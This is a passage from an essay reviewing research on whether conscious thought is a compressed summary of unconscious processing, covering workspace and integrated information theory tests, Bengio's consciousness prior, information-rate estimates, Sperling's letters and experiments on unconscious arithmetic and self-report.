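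In another session, the same people heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic or clicking when a green circle appeared. They were occasionally asked what was on their mind, and 19 percent of the answers were "the sound". The responses still split into two groups, though the vowels had to be somewhat louder, and the group a response fell into predicted whether people would say they had been thinking of the sound. So the all-or-none response doesn't depend on having to report each vowel.

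The *P300*, a large brain wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, did disappear when people had no task involving the sounds. Workspace theorists had proposed it as a signature of conscious access, but Sergent and colleagues conclude that it reflects decisions. They suggest that awareness without a task uses only part of the workspace. They call this part a "global playground", where the brain shares and holds information for a few hundred milliseconds without any particular goal.

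The experiment is better evidence for ignition than for a global broadcast. Scalp electrodes locate activity poorly, and the researchers acknowledge that the apparent frontal activity in the session without a task might have come from the temporal lobes, which process sound. In that case the all-or-none response could be local. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* reports more precise recordings, made inside the brains of people who looked at a barely visible striped pattern. Prefrontal activity and the connections between many regions were stronger when people saw the pattern than when they missed it. The design reduced the influence of preparing a movement.

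### The test against integrated information theory

Supporters of a theory usually design the experiments that test it. To avoid this, the Cogitate Consortium brought together proponents of workspace theory and of *integrated information theory*, along with neutral researchers. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole. Its proponents expect to find this capacity mainly at the back of the cortex. The two sides agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

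*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI, which locates brain activity well, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which times it well. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to press a button when they saw either of two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. With those targets, letters were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study the response to something that people saw but didn't need to report.

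| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about a picture? | Prefrontal cortex carries its category and orientation | The back of the cortex is enough | Prefrontal cortex carried category but little or no orientation; adding it to the back gave no improvement |
| What happens while the picture stays visible? | Prefrontal cortex ignites when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal cortex responded only to the appearance; some sites at the back stayed active |
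| Which areas synchronise? | Specialised visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | Early and specialised visual areas, throughout | Neither, on the planned measure |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the absence of ignition when a picture vanished. People then become aware of a blank screen, so the workspace should update. Of 655 electrodes in prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responding both when it appeared and when it vanished. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual cortex, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that insensitive methods can't explain its absence in prefrontal cortex. Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, had independently found a prefrontal response when a picture appeared but not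 when it vanished.

Integrated information theory failed most clearly on its prediction that synchronisation would last. The test was limited, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. But the theory had other difficulties. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active for as long as the face was visible, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while people were still looking at it.

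The workspace theorists' reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, emphasises the predictions that the experiment confirmed. Visible pictures caused a brief prefrontal ignition, however long they lasted and whether or not they mattered to the task. An exploratory analysis also showed brief connections between prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, as the theory predicts. The reply adds that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That is a fair point about the experiment's scope, but it doesn't explain why there was no second response when the pictures disappeared. The theory's proponents had agreed to treat that response as a test.

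*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three predictions are peripheral to both theories, because predicting a pattern of brain activity from either theory requires many extra assumptions. A workspace theorist could drop the second ignition, or move the workspace elsewhere in the brain, and keep the ideas of competition and broadcast. This would protect the theory from a failed prediction about prefrontal cortex, but a successful prediction, such as the ignition at the beginning, would then also count for little.

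The result about orientation bears most directly on the summary account. Using electrodes inside the skull, the researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain and about 70 percent from prefrontal activity. Guessing would give 50 percent. They could also tell which way a face was turned with about 95 percent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, but not from prefrontal activity. With MEG, their accuracy for orientation from prefrontal activity was 35 percent, slightly above the 33 percent expected by chance, possibly because signals had leaked from other areas. They also could not tell from prefrontal activity which face or object people saw.

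Ferrante and colleagues ask whether prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract content, such as "a face". If so, the broadcast is compressed, as claim 3 requires, but people are conscious of more than it contains, since they could see which way the face was turned. Alternatively, the details might stay in visual cortex until another process uses them, in which case they would be available for report without having been broadcast. The experiment may also have missed information in individual prefrontal neurons, which it didn't record. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the two theories planned in monkeys and mice.

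### Theories that deny the broadcast

According to integrated information theory, one of three main rivals, an experience is a structure of causes and effects within a network, not a message the network sends elsewhere. Its proponents expect that people would still see faces if their prefrontal cortex were inactive, though the experience might lose some abstract aspects.

*Recurrent processing theory*, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that feedback between sensory areas is enough for experience and that access comes later, if at all. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) point out in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that this implies a person could experience something while firmly denying it.

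According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents that state, roughly by registering that it is seeing or thinking something. Some versions place the content of visual experience in prefrontal cortex, so the missing orientation information is a problem for them too. In other versions, the content is in visual areas, and prefrontal cortex is needed only to make it conscious. Dehaene and Naccache borrow from this tradition when they add *self-monitoring*, the ability to detect one's own errors and judge what one knows, as a second ingredient of consciousness.

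Recurrent processing, integrated information and higher-order theorists all deny that being broadcast makes a content conscious. The first two groups also deny that a conscious content has to be accessible. A higher-order theorist could agree that conscious contents are few and selected, but would say that monitoring makes them conscious.

Much of this disagreement is about phenomenal consciousness rather than access. Lamme could accept that people report only what spreads beyond their sensory areas, and still think they experience much more. So the rivals can accept that what people can report and reason about is a small selection of information shared widely across the brain.

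Mudrik and colleagues try to combine the two camps. They note that prefrontal activity usually shrinks considerably when people don't have to report what they see, but that in most such studies some parts, such as the inferior frontal cortex, remain linked to seeing. This counts against both a broadcast to the whole brain and the view that sensory areas are sufficient. They propose that a state is conscious only if its content has the right form to be experienced and other systems have access to it. An AI system with access to its own internal states might meet only the second condition. Dehaene and Naccache disagree, because they hold that being conscious of something is simply having it enter the workspace.

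## How much a conscious summary leaves out

A global workspace could broadcast a representation in full, so finding a workspace in the brain wouldn't show that conscious thought is a summary. A *summary* is much smaller than its source, keeps what matters for some use, and has a user. "Rain by four" summarizes the millions of numbers in a weather model for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A few of those numbers picked at random would also be much smaller than the model, but they wouldn't be a summary because they wouldn't help that person decide.

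Estimates of how much consciousness leaves out mostly count bits. By that measure, a weather forecast discards nearly all the data behind it, yet people may decide whether to carry an umbrella just as well with the forecast as with the full data.

### The executive summary

Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed in the 1990s that consciousness serves planning. Koch sets out the reasoning in the last chapter of *The Quest for Consciousness*, which the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science published in 2004. Some simple animals may run entirely on fixed routines, each linking one kind of input to one kind of response. A mammal has so many senses and possible movements that fixed routines for everything would take up too much room in its skull. If 20 features of a scene can each be present or absent, there are already over a million combinations. Koch suggests that evolution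 instead produced one flexible system for planning and dealing with the unexpected. In his account, consciousness gives this system selected aspects of the environment in compact form, and a short-term memory keeps them available.

Crick and Koch call the many remaining routines zombie systems, after the philosophers' imaginary people who behave normally but experience nothing. Porterfield (2010), in *Be Aware of Your Inner Zombie*, gives two of Koch's examples. Most people who type well can't say which finger they use for the letter F until they mime the movement. Koch once lengthened his stride while running on a trail to avoid a rattlesnake he had not yet consciously seen. He estimates that such systems carry out about 90 percent of our activities, but that number depends heavily on what counts as one activity.

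In Koch's account, zombie systems work only in the present. A person can shake an outstretched hand automatically, but responding to it after a delay of several seconds requires the slower, conscious system. He therefore proposes a delay as a rough test of consciousness in animals and babies. The test directly shows only that an animal or baby can hold on to information and act on it later. Inferring consciousness from this ability relies on how closely the two go together in people.

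The proposal also implies that the neurons supplying the summary must connect to the planning areas at the front of the brain. In monkeys, no neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, send their output that far forward. Crick and Koch concluded that activity in the primary visual cortex is necessary for normal sight but not sufficient for it. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2016), a later review by Koch and several co-authors, places the neural basis of conscious perception mainly at the back of the cortex, outside the network that monitors tasks and produces reports. On this view, planning areas could still use the summary, but their use of it wouldn't be what makes it conscious.

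### Who reads the summary

If conscious thought is an executive summary, it seems to need someone to read it. If a little person in the head, or *homunculus*, reads and understands the summary, we have to explain how that person's mind works. Putting a second little person inside the first would only postpone the problem.

Crick and Koch accept the idea of a homunculus. They suggest that the front of the cortex in effect observes the sensory areas at the back, and that this produces the feeling of being someone inside one's own head. Koch argues that no infinite regress follows if the homunculus is unconscious or does less than the whole conscious mind. *The Unconscious Homunculus* (Crick and Koch, 2000) connects this idea with Jackendoff's intermediate-level theory, which implies that people are not directly conscious of their thoughts.

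The regress stops if the reader does less than the mind it helps explain. A reader that understood everything would be just as hard to explain even if it were unconscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that inner agents are harmless if each has only part of the ability they jointly explain, and if we can keep dividing the work until a simple machine could do each piece. In planning an afternoon, for instance, one process might only lower the score of outdoor activities whenever "rain" is active, and another might only pick the activity with the highest score, so neither has to understand rain.

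Dennett objected to the idea of a single place or moment at which contents arrive for viewing, which he called the Cartesian theatre. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that many processes revise their contents in parallel, and that there is no set point a content must reach to become conscious. His objection is a problem for a summary with one reader in a fixed location, but much less of a problem for a summary that many simple processes use in different ways.

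Nizami replies in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that neither Dennett nor the psychologist Fred Attneave eliminated the homunculus. In Nizami's view, neuroscientists who infer events in the world from a neuron's signals are taking the place of an inner interpreter. This is a useful warning about how scientists describe the brain, but a process can respond to a signal without anyone interpreting it, as a thermostat does.

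If Crick and Koch are right, conscious content informs an unconscious planner, as the weak reading says. But people learn what the planner has decided only through the images or inner sentences that its decisions produce. These are reports of unconscious work, which is closer to the strong reading.

### The consciousness prior

Yoshua Bengio turned the idea of a small conscious selection into a design for neural networks. A *prior* is an assumption that a learning system starts with, before it sees any data. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, describes a system with two states, which it updates at each moment *t*:

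- *h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)
- *c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

The first state, *h*, is a very long vector that stands for nearly everything the brain represents at a given moment. A network, *F*, computes it from the current observation, *s*, and the previous *h*. The conscious state, *c*, is a very short vector. A second network, *C*, uses attention to select a few elements of *h*, based partly on the previous *c*. A random input, *z*, varies the selection so that the system can explore different interpretations or plans.

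One of Bengio's examples is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. Whether the pile will fall off may be easy to predict from two variables, such as how far it leans and how close it is to the edge, even though nobody can predict where each block will land, let alone every pixel of the resulting image. The conscious state could contain just those two variables and the prediction. Later, a third network scores how well the stored prediction agrees with the new *h*. The conscious state also affects how the system forms *h*, because training then adjusts *F* as well, so that *h* comes to contain variables like "leaning" that make short, reliable predictions possible.

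A short conscious summary works only if useful statements about the world involve few variables at a time. Suppose a system has 100 yes-or-no variables. A table with a probability for every combination would need about 10³⁰ entries. If the system's knowledge instead consists of 200 statements that each connect three variables, each statement needs eight entries, for a total of 1,600. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio developed this assumption in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), where they call the structure a *sparse factor graph*. They suggest that evolution may have enforced the assumption by keeping working memory small.

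The assumption covers only knowledge that people can put into words. This restriction is sensible because much of what people know doesn't take the form of short statements. Recognising a friend's face, for example, depends on many details at once. So conscious thought could contain little information either because the world is simple in the relevant respects or because people consciously reason only about its simple parts.

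Bengio also adds a network that turns the conscious summary, the vector *c*, into a sentence. He expects this step to lose information because visual imagery is hard to put into words. His model therefore loses information twice, from *h* to *c* and from *c* to the sentence. He describes reasoning as combining conscious states one after another to reach predictions and actions, which fits the weak reading.

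The paper proposed experiments but reported none, and it didn't settle how the system should learn what to attend to. If the only goal were to predict correctly, the system would learn to attend to trivial facts, such as that the table will still be there in a second. Bengio thought the rewards an agent receives for its actions might eventually solve this problem.

### What researchers built on it

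Several later designs used Bengio's prior. *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) combined it with Dehaene's version of the workspace in a plan for digital assistants. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) applied it to graphs, which are networks of linked items. One layer computes over the whole graph, while attention moves step by step through a few selected items and links, which make up the conscious thought.

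*The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related model of perception and memory. A layer of vectors acts as the workspace, and a second layer contains one symbol for each concept. The model turns a scene into short statements such as "Sparky looks at Jack". Only active symbols reach the rest of the brain, but each one also sends its own vector back to the workspace. The symbols are therefore a compressed output that also affects later computation in the workspace.

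Goyal, Bengio and colleagues tested the value of a bottleneck more directly in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). Their networks consist of many modules, each with its own vector. At each step, the modules compete to write to a small number of memory slots, then all of them read the slots and update themselves. In a standard transformer, every position can exchange information with every other, so 100 positions require 10,000 comparisons. With 100 modules and eight slots, writing and reading take 800 comparisons each, or 1,600 in total.

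The shared workspace often matched or beat direct exchange between parts of the network, for example on questions about how shapes in a picture relate. This suggests that a narrow channel can help the parts work together, as well as save computation. But the slots hold vectors that nobody trained to be reportable, so the result supports only the idea that a small shared memory is useful.

### Ten bits per second

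Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can identify one of 1,024 options.

The paper's main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words per minute, which is 10 characters per second at five characters per word. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down dramatically when typing random characters. Differences in how hard the typist strikes a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

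The other figures come from similar calculations:

| Source of the information | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Optic nerve of one eye | 1 million fibres × 50 spikes × 2 bits | up to 100 million |
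| Cones of one eye (cells for colour vision) | 6 million cells × 270 bits | 1.6 billion |

Slow fingers probably don't explain the low rates, since the figures for the Rubik's cube and the binary digits cover only the time people spent looking. Zheng and Meister estimate that sensory input carries about 100 million times as much information per second as behaviour. Most of their behavioural figures are between 5 and 20 bits per second, though reading and recognising objects reach 30 to 50. They list 13 for following spoken English and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages, so the method of counting may matter a lot, and "about 10" is best read as an order of magnitude.

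They don't know why the figure is so low. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider moves one at a time, although a player who could examine many at once would have a huge advantage.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that control standing, walking and recovering from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His criticism is compatible with the summary account, which is about what becomes conscious.

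A more serious problem is that behaviour may not reveal everything a person is conscious of. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits include only choices that change the outcome of a task, and that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible. The typist might be conscious of the paper's colour, an itch and a plan for dinner, none of which affects the text. The figure therefore measures how fast people can turn information into correct answers. It puts a limit on conscious content only if we assume people could have reported all of it just as fast.

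The sensory figure has the opposite problem, because it measures how much information the cones *can* transmit. Neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, so much of what they send is repetition. According to Zheng and Meister's figures, the retina reduces the information rate at least tenfold before the signal leaves the eye. The ratio between the rates of the optic nerve and behaviour is therefore at most about 10 million. That is still enormous, but neither ratio measures how much unconscious *thinking* takes place, because an unprocessed image isn't a thought.

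The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure its meaning. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its indiscriminate use in other fields. A message such as "same place as last time" contains few bits, but it can direct someone to a particular table in a particular café. Jiang explains that a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language and a history. A conscious summary could be effective for the same reason, since the unconscious processes that use it already have a lot of information.

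### Why rich states don't fit into words

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2024), Xu Ji, Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, including Bengio, used information theory to explain why experiences are hard to describe. They define the *richness* of a state as the amount of information in it, and its *ineffability* as the amount that is lost when the brain turns the state into something else, such as a sentence.

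Suppose a person can experience 1,024 equally likely shades but has only eight colour words, each covering 128 shades. The experience contains 10 bits of information and the word contains 3, so a listener who understands the word perfectly is still missing 7 bits.

Ji and colleagues argue that much of the loss happens before a person chooses any words. In their account, brain activity tends to settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called *attractors*, which working memory can hold. Different activity can settle into the same pattern, much as balls released from different places on a hillside can roll into the same valley, so the pattern doesn't preserve the details of the activity that led to it. Speech then discards more, and listeners have to reconstruct the experience with their own brains, which works better if those brains resemble the speaker's. A comparable loss occurs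 when a language model turns a vector into a token.

No system can turn 1,024 states into eight without losing the differences between some of them. It is less certain that people experience the rich activity before it settles. If they are conscious only of the settled pattern, the details were never part of the experience, and there is much less to explain. Ned Block and his critics have argued about a version of this question for years, mostly over George Sperling's 1960 experiment on visual memory.

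### Sperling's letters

George Sperling showed people 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to name as many as possible, they managed about four, though they often said they had seen more. When he instead played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished, to indicate which row to name, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Because they didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have had about three letters available from each row, or about nine in total. If the tone came a second later, this advantage mostly disappeared.

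Sperling's result shows that the brain briefly stores more than people can report, in what is now called *iconic memory*. Block argues that the contents of this store are conscious, because people say they saw all the letters and the tone seems to let them pick from something they were already experiencing. If he is right, phenomenal consciousness contains more than access consciousness, which has room for only about four letters. Block calls this *overflow*.

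Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, proposed two forms of visual awareness, a very fast one linked to iconic memory and a slower one that depends on attention and short-term memory. Koch and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Attention and consciousness*, also list iconic memory among the things people can be conscious of without deliberately attending to them. So someone can believe that consciousness is an executive summary without believing that people experience only what they can report.

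One reply to Block is that the nine letters were available but mostly unconscious, and that the tone brought one row into consciousness. The experiment is compatible with this, because it measures which letters people can name after the tone, not what they experienced before it. Anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why people say they saw all the letters.

Critics of Block, including Dennett, answer that people see a gist plus a few details. They see that there are letters everywhere and perhaps identify four of them, and this feels like seeing all 12. Zheng and Meister similarly explain why whole scenes seem sharp and colourful. People find detail wherever they look, so they assume it was in their experience all along.

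There is good evidence that people can grasp a gist without the details. Koch and Tsuchiya report that 30 milliseconds is enough to get the gist of a scene. They describe experiments in which people did a demanding task at the centre of a screen while an image flashed at the edge. People could still tell whether a picture contained an animal, but they couldn't tell a disc that was red on the left and green on the right from its mirror image.

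In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested the gist explanation with a version of Sperling's display. They replaced some of the letters people weren't asked about with rotated or mirrored ones, and people often believed they had seen only normal letters. In 2020, Michael Cohen and colleagues gradually removed colour from the edges of scenes that people were exploring in virtual reality. Almost a third of people noticed nothing wrong even when less than 5 percent of the display was still in colour.

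These experiments show that people are poor judges of how detailed their experience is, which weakens Block's appeal to their reports. But they don't settle the dispute, because people may experience something without noticing when it changes. In 2014, Zohar Bronfman and colleagues found that people could judge how varied the colours of letters were in rows they had been told to ignore, while still remembering as many letters from the row they had been asked to remember. They took this as evidence that people experience the individual colours. Two years later, Emily Ward and colleagues showed that people can judge the variety of colours while missing changes to individual ones, so they may experience only the overall variety.

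The dispute over Sperling's display concerns little information. If each letter is one of 20 equally likely consonants, it carries about 4.3 bits, so four letters carry about 17 bits and nine carry about 39. Even if Block is right that people are conscious of all nine letters, naming them takes only about 22 more bits than naming four. He could also count the letters' exact shapes and positions, which would add more bits.

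The gist reply extends the summary account to experience itself, since it treats "letters everywhere" as a compressed description of letters the person can't name. If Block is right, the claim that the conscious part of thinking is a small selection holds only for what people can use and report.

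## What people can think without awareness, and how well they report it

Claim 4 of the summary account is that conscious content only reports thinking done elsewhere. Two kinds of evidence seem to support it. Some experiments suggest that people can reason about things they never become aware of, which would make conscious thoughts unnecessary for reasoning. In others, people explain their own behaviour wrongly, as if they couldn't observe the thinking behind it. These findings bear on different questions, because people might need conscious thoughts to reason and still describe their reasoning badly afterwards.

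### Two steps with an unseen digit

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene, in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), studied whether people can use the result of one mental operation in another without awareness. Participants added two to a digit, or subtracted two from it, and then said whether the result was larger or smaller than five.

*L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* (Dehaene, 2009; slides) describes a version with masked digits, which people don't consciously see. The digit was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and people had to guess the answer in each of four tasks: naming it, adding 2, comparing it with 5, or adding 2 and then comparing the result with 5. They did better than chance on the first three tasks but not on the combined one. The most informative trials for the combined task were those where skipping the addition gives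 the wrong answer, as with 4, which is smaller than 5 while 4 + 2 is larger.

People don't chain the steps perfectly even when they can see the digit. Sackur and Dehaene found that the comparison seems to begin before the addition has finished, and at first uses the original digit. Someone who sees a 4 therefore starts to prepare the answer "smaller" before changing to "larger". This suggests that the brain tends to run both operations at once, and that running them in order takes effort.

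The failure to chain steps with masked digits could have a simpler cause than the lack of awareness, because a weak signal may get weaker at each step. Suppose that two yes-or-no steps are each right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. The final answer is right if both steps are right (36 percent of the time) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out (16 percent). That makes 52 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. This explanation wouldn't work if all the errors came from failing to register the digit, since the combined task should then be as easy as the single steps.

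Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, tested 40 people on decisions of three levels of difficulty, with the same masking throughout. Each trial ended with a sentence whose last word was masked:

| Decision | What people knew | Masked word | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a friend hire Edward? | Edward is either stupid or clever | "stupid" or "clever" | 58% |
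| Should Mary hire John? | Mary wants a physicist | "physicist" or "accountant" | 54% |
| Should Mary hire John? | Mary wants someone with a science degree | "physicist" or "accountant" | 52% |

The evidence that people did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing was very strong for the first kind of decision, moderate for the second and inconclusive for the third. However, a direct comparison of the second and third favoured there being no difference, so the experiment doesn't show that unconscious processing stops when inference begins. A signal that weakened with each step would also produce a gradual decline.

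*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) uses a computer model built from simulated neurons and semantic pointers to show how chaining could depend on a workspace. In the model, information outside the workspace has only brief and limited effects, whereas the workspace can hold a result and send it to whichever process uses it next. Conscious content in such a system is part of the calculation, as on the weak reading.

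### Claims of unconscious arithmetic

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reported that people can do much more than a single step without awareness. They showed an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, a technique called *continuous flash suppression* that can keep an image out of awareness for seconds. After 1.7 or 2 seconds, a visible number appeared, and people read it aloud about 15 milliseconds faster when it was the answer to the equation.

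If people really solved the equation, they chained two subtractions without awareness. A second experiment, with 30 people in the analysis, found a similar effect for subtraction. Neither experiment found an effect for addition, although people solve additions faster than subtractions when they can see them. In a third experiment, the problem had only two numbers to add, such as "8 + 7 =", and people then judged visible statements such as "9 + 6 = 15". They made errors on 3.2 percent of trials when the two sums matched and 4.4 percent when they didn't.

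The psychologist David Shanks argues in *Regressive research* that such results can arise without any unconscious arithmetic. In the first experiment, 42 people also took an awareness test, saying whether the first digit of a suppressed equation was odd or even. They were right about 65 percent of the time on average, so many were partly aware of the equations. Sklar and colleagues excluded the 25 who scored too well or said they had seen something, and analysed the other 17.

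The problem with this procedure is *regression to the mean*. Scores on a short test depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include some people who were partly aware but guessed badly. Their bad luck doesn't carry over to the reading task, where their partial awareness can still make them faster. Shanks illustrated this with an experiment on visual search, in which 14 of 40 people scored at or below chance on a test of awareness. When those 14 took the test again, nine did better and two did worse.

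He then simulated the arithmetic experiment with a model in which nobody could benefit from an equation without some awareness of it. The simulated people who counted as unaware were still about 11 milliseconds faster when the number was the equation's answer. The original data are therefore weak evidence for unconscious arithmetic, though the simulation doesn't rule it out.

Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the same data, and Moors told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that the evidence was much weaker than they had thought. Seeing a number usually speeds up responses to nearby numbers too, so after "9 − 3 − 4 =", where the answer is 2, people should read 3 faster than 8, but the data didn't show this pattern.

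The first published version of a replication of the experiment, with 94 people, reported an effect for addition but not for subtraction. The researchers retracted it after finding a coding error, and a corrected analysis showed neither effect. A later version, *A direct replication*, reports an effect for subtraction. *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the replication as a success but quotes its description of the effect as weak. Because the result has changed so much, it gives little support to unconscious arithmetic.

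In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) tested whether people follow an instruction to add that they can't see, as François Ric and Dominique Muller had reported in 2012. In Tal and Mudrik's version, the masked word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds, followed by two masked digits for 20 milliseconds. After another 1.2 seconds, people saw a number or a letter and had to say which it was. If they had unconsciously followed the instruction, the digits 2 and 3 should have helped them recognise a 5 faster after "add" but not after "feel".

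Ric and Muller's main experiment had 32 people. Tal and Mudrik analysed 126 in each of two experiments, with three times as many trials per person, and found no effect in either. The results were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The second experiment followed the original more closely and left some people partly aware of the words and digits, but even they showed no sign of having added the digits. So the task may be too hard when the words and digits appear so briefly, whether or not people are aware of them. Tal and Mudrik can't tell whether people failed to read the instruction, to apply it, or to retain the result for more than a second.

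An average of zero could hide real effects if some people speed up and others slow down. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* examines this possibility for failed experiments of this kind and concludes, as its title says, that individual differences don't hide such effects. However, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* cites studies in which people seemed to combine the meanings of two numbers they couldn't see. The evidence is therefore fairly good for single operations on unseen numbers and mixed for combining two numbers, and there is no reliable evidence for a chain of steps.

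### What a need for awareness would show

On the strong reading, someone multiplying 27 by 14 should get the answer even if the intermediate result, 270, never becomes conscious. If people can't chain steps without awareness, this prediction is wrong.

The weak reading could still be true, because it allows each *step* to be unconscious even if a result has to become conscious before the next step can use it.

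A defender of the strong reading can reply that masking also makes the brain's response to the digit weaker and shorter. Chaining may require a strong, lasting signal, which also produces awareness, while the awareness itself does nothing. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare aware and unaware trials with equally strong signals, and none of these experiments does that. The failures of chaining are therefore evidence against the strong reading, but they don't refute it.

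The experiments may also underestimate unconscious thinking, because they hide the problem itself from participants. In everyday life, people usually know what the problem is and are unaware only of how they solve it.

### Deciding while distracted

Psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis's unconscious thought theory is about problems that people have already examined consciously. According to the theory, conscious deliberation helps less as decisions become more complex. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2006, people read descriptions of four cars, with either four or 12 features each. The best car had 75 percent favourable features. One group then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the other solved anagrams. When the cars had 12 features, the people who had solved anagrams made better choices.

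Dehaene objects that the people solving anagrams had already studied the cars consciously and could have kept thinking about them between puzzles. He also cites a 2008 study by Arnaud Rey and colleagues, which suggested that deliberation had made people's choices worse than immediate decisions, and that distraction hadn't improved them. People may judge the cars well while reading about them, then judge them less well after dwelling on a few features.

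In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people under the conditions that the theory's supporters considered best for finding the effect, and found no advantage from distraction. Their meta-analysis of earlier studies showed that only studies with small samples had reported an advantage. This pattern is a common sign of a false result. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large difference, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the effect.

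The failed replication removes the evidence that distracted people decide *better*, but they may still think unconsciously. Dehaene thinks a more limited idea is worth considering: intuition is good at weighing many features at once, much as people can judge the average size of many objects at a glance. A network can weigh 12 features in one step, by multiplying each by its importance and adding the products. Choosing a car this way requires no intermediate results, whereas multiplying 27 by 14 does.

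### Explaining one's own choices

According to *The habituation of higher-order conscious processes* (Elsabbagh, Wright-Wilson and colleagues, 2023), a recurring idea in psychology is that people are conscious of the outputs of mental operations but not of the operations themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in 1977. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices. The shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

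Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a reasoning experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Many then realised within a minute that they could tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them said the hint had helped.

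Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what makes people act. Outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. But outsiders can guess right, so this agreement doesn't show that the participants had no better information. When both groups were wrong, their agreement is stronger evidence that the participants had no better information.

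Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected choices in the stockings experiment only indirectly. If people examined the stockings from left to right and tended to keep the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they would choose the last pair most often. Someone who said "this pair felt softer" might then have given the true reason for the choice, without knowing why the pair felt softer.

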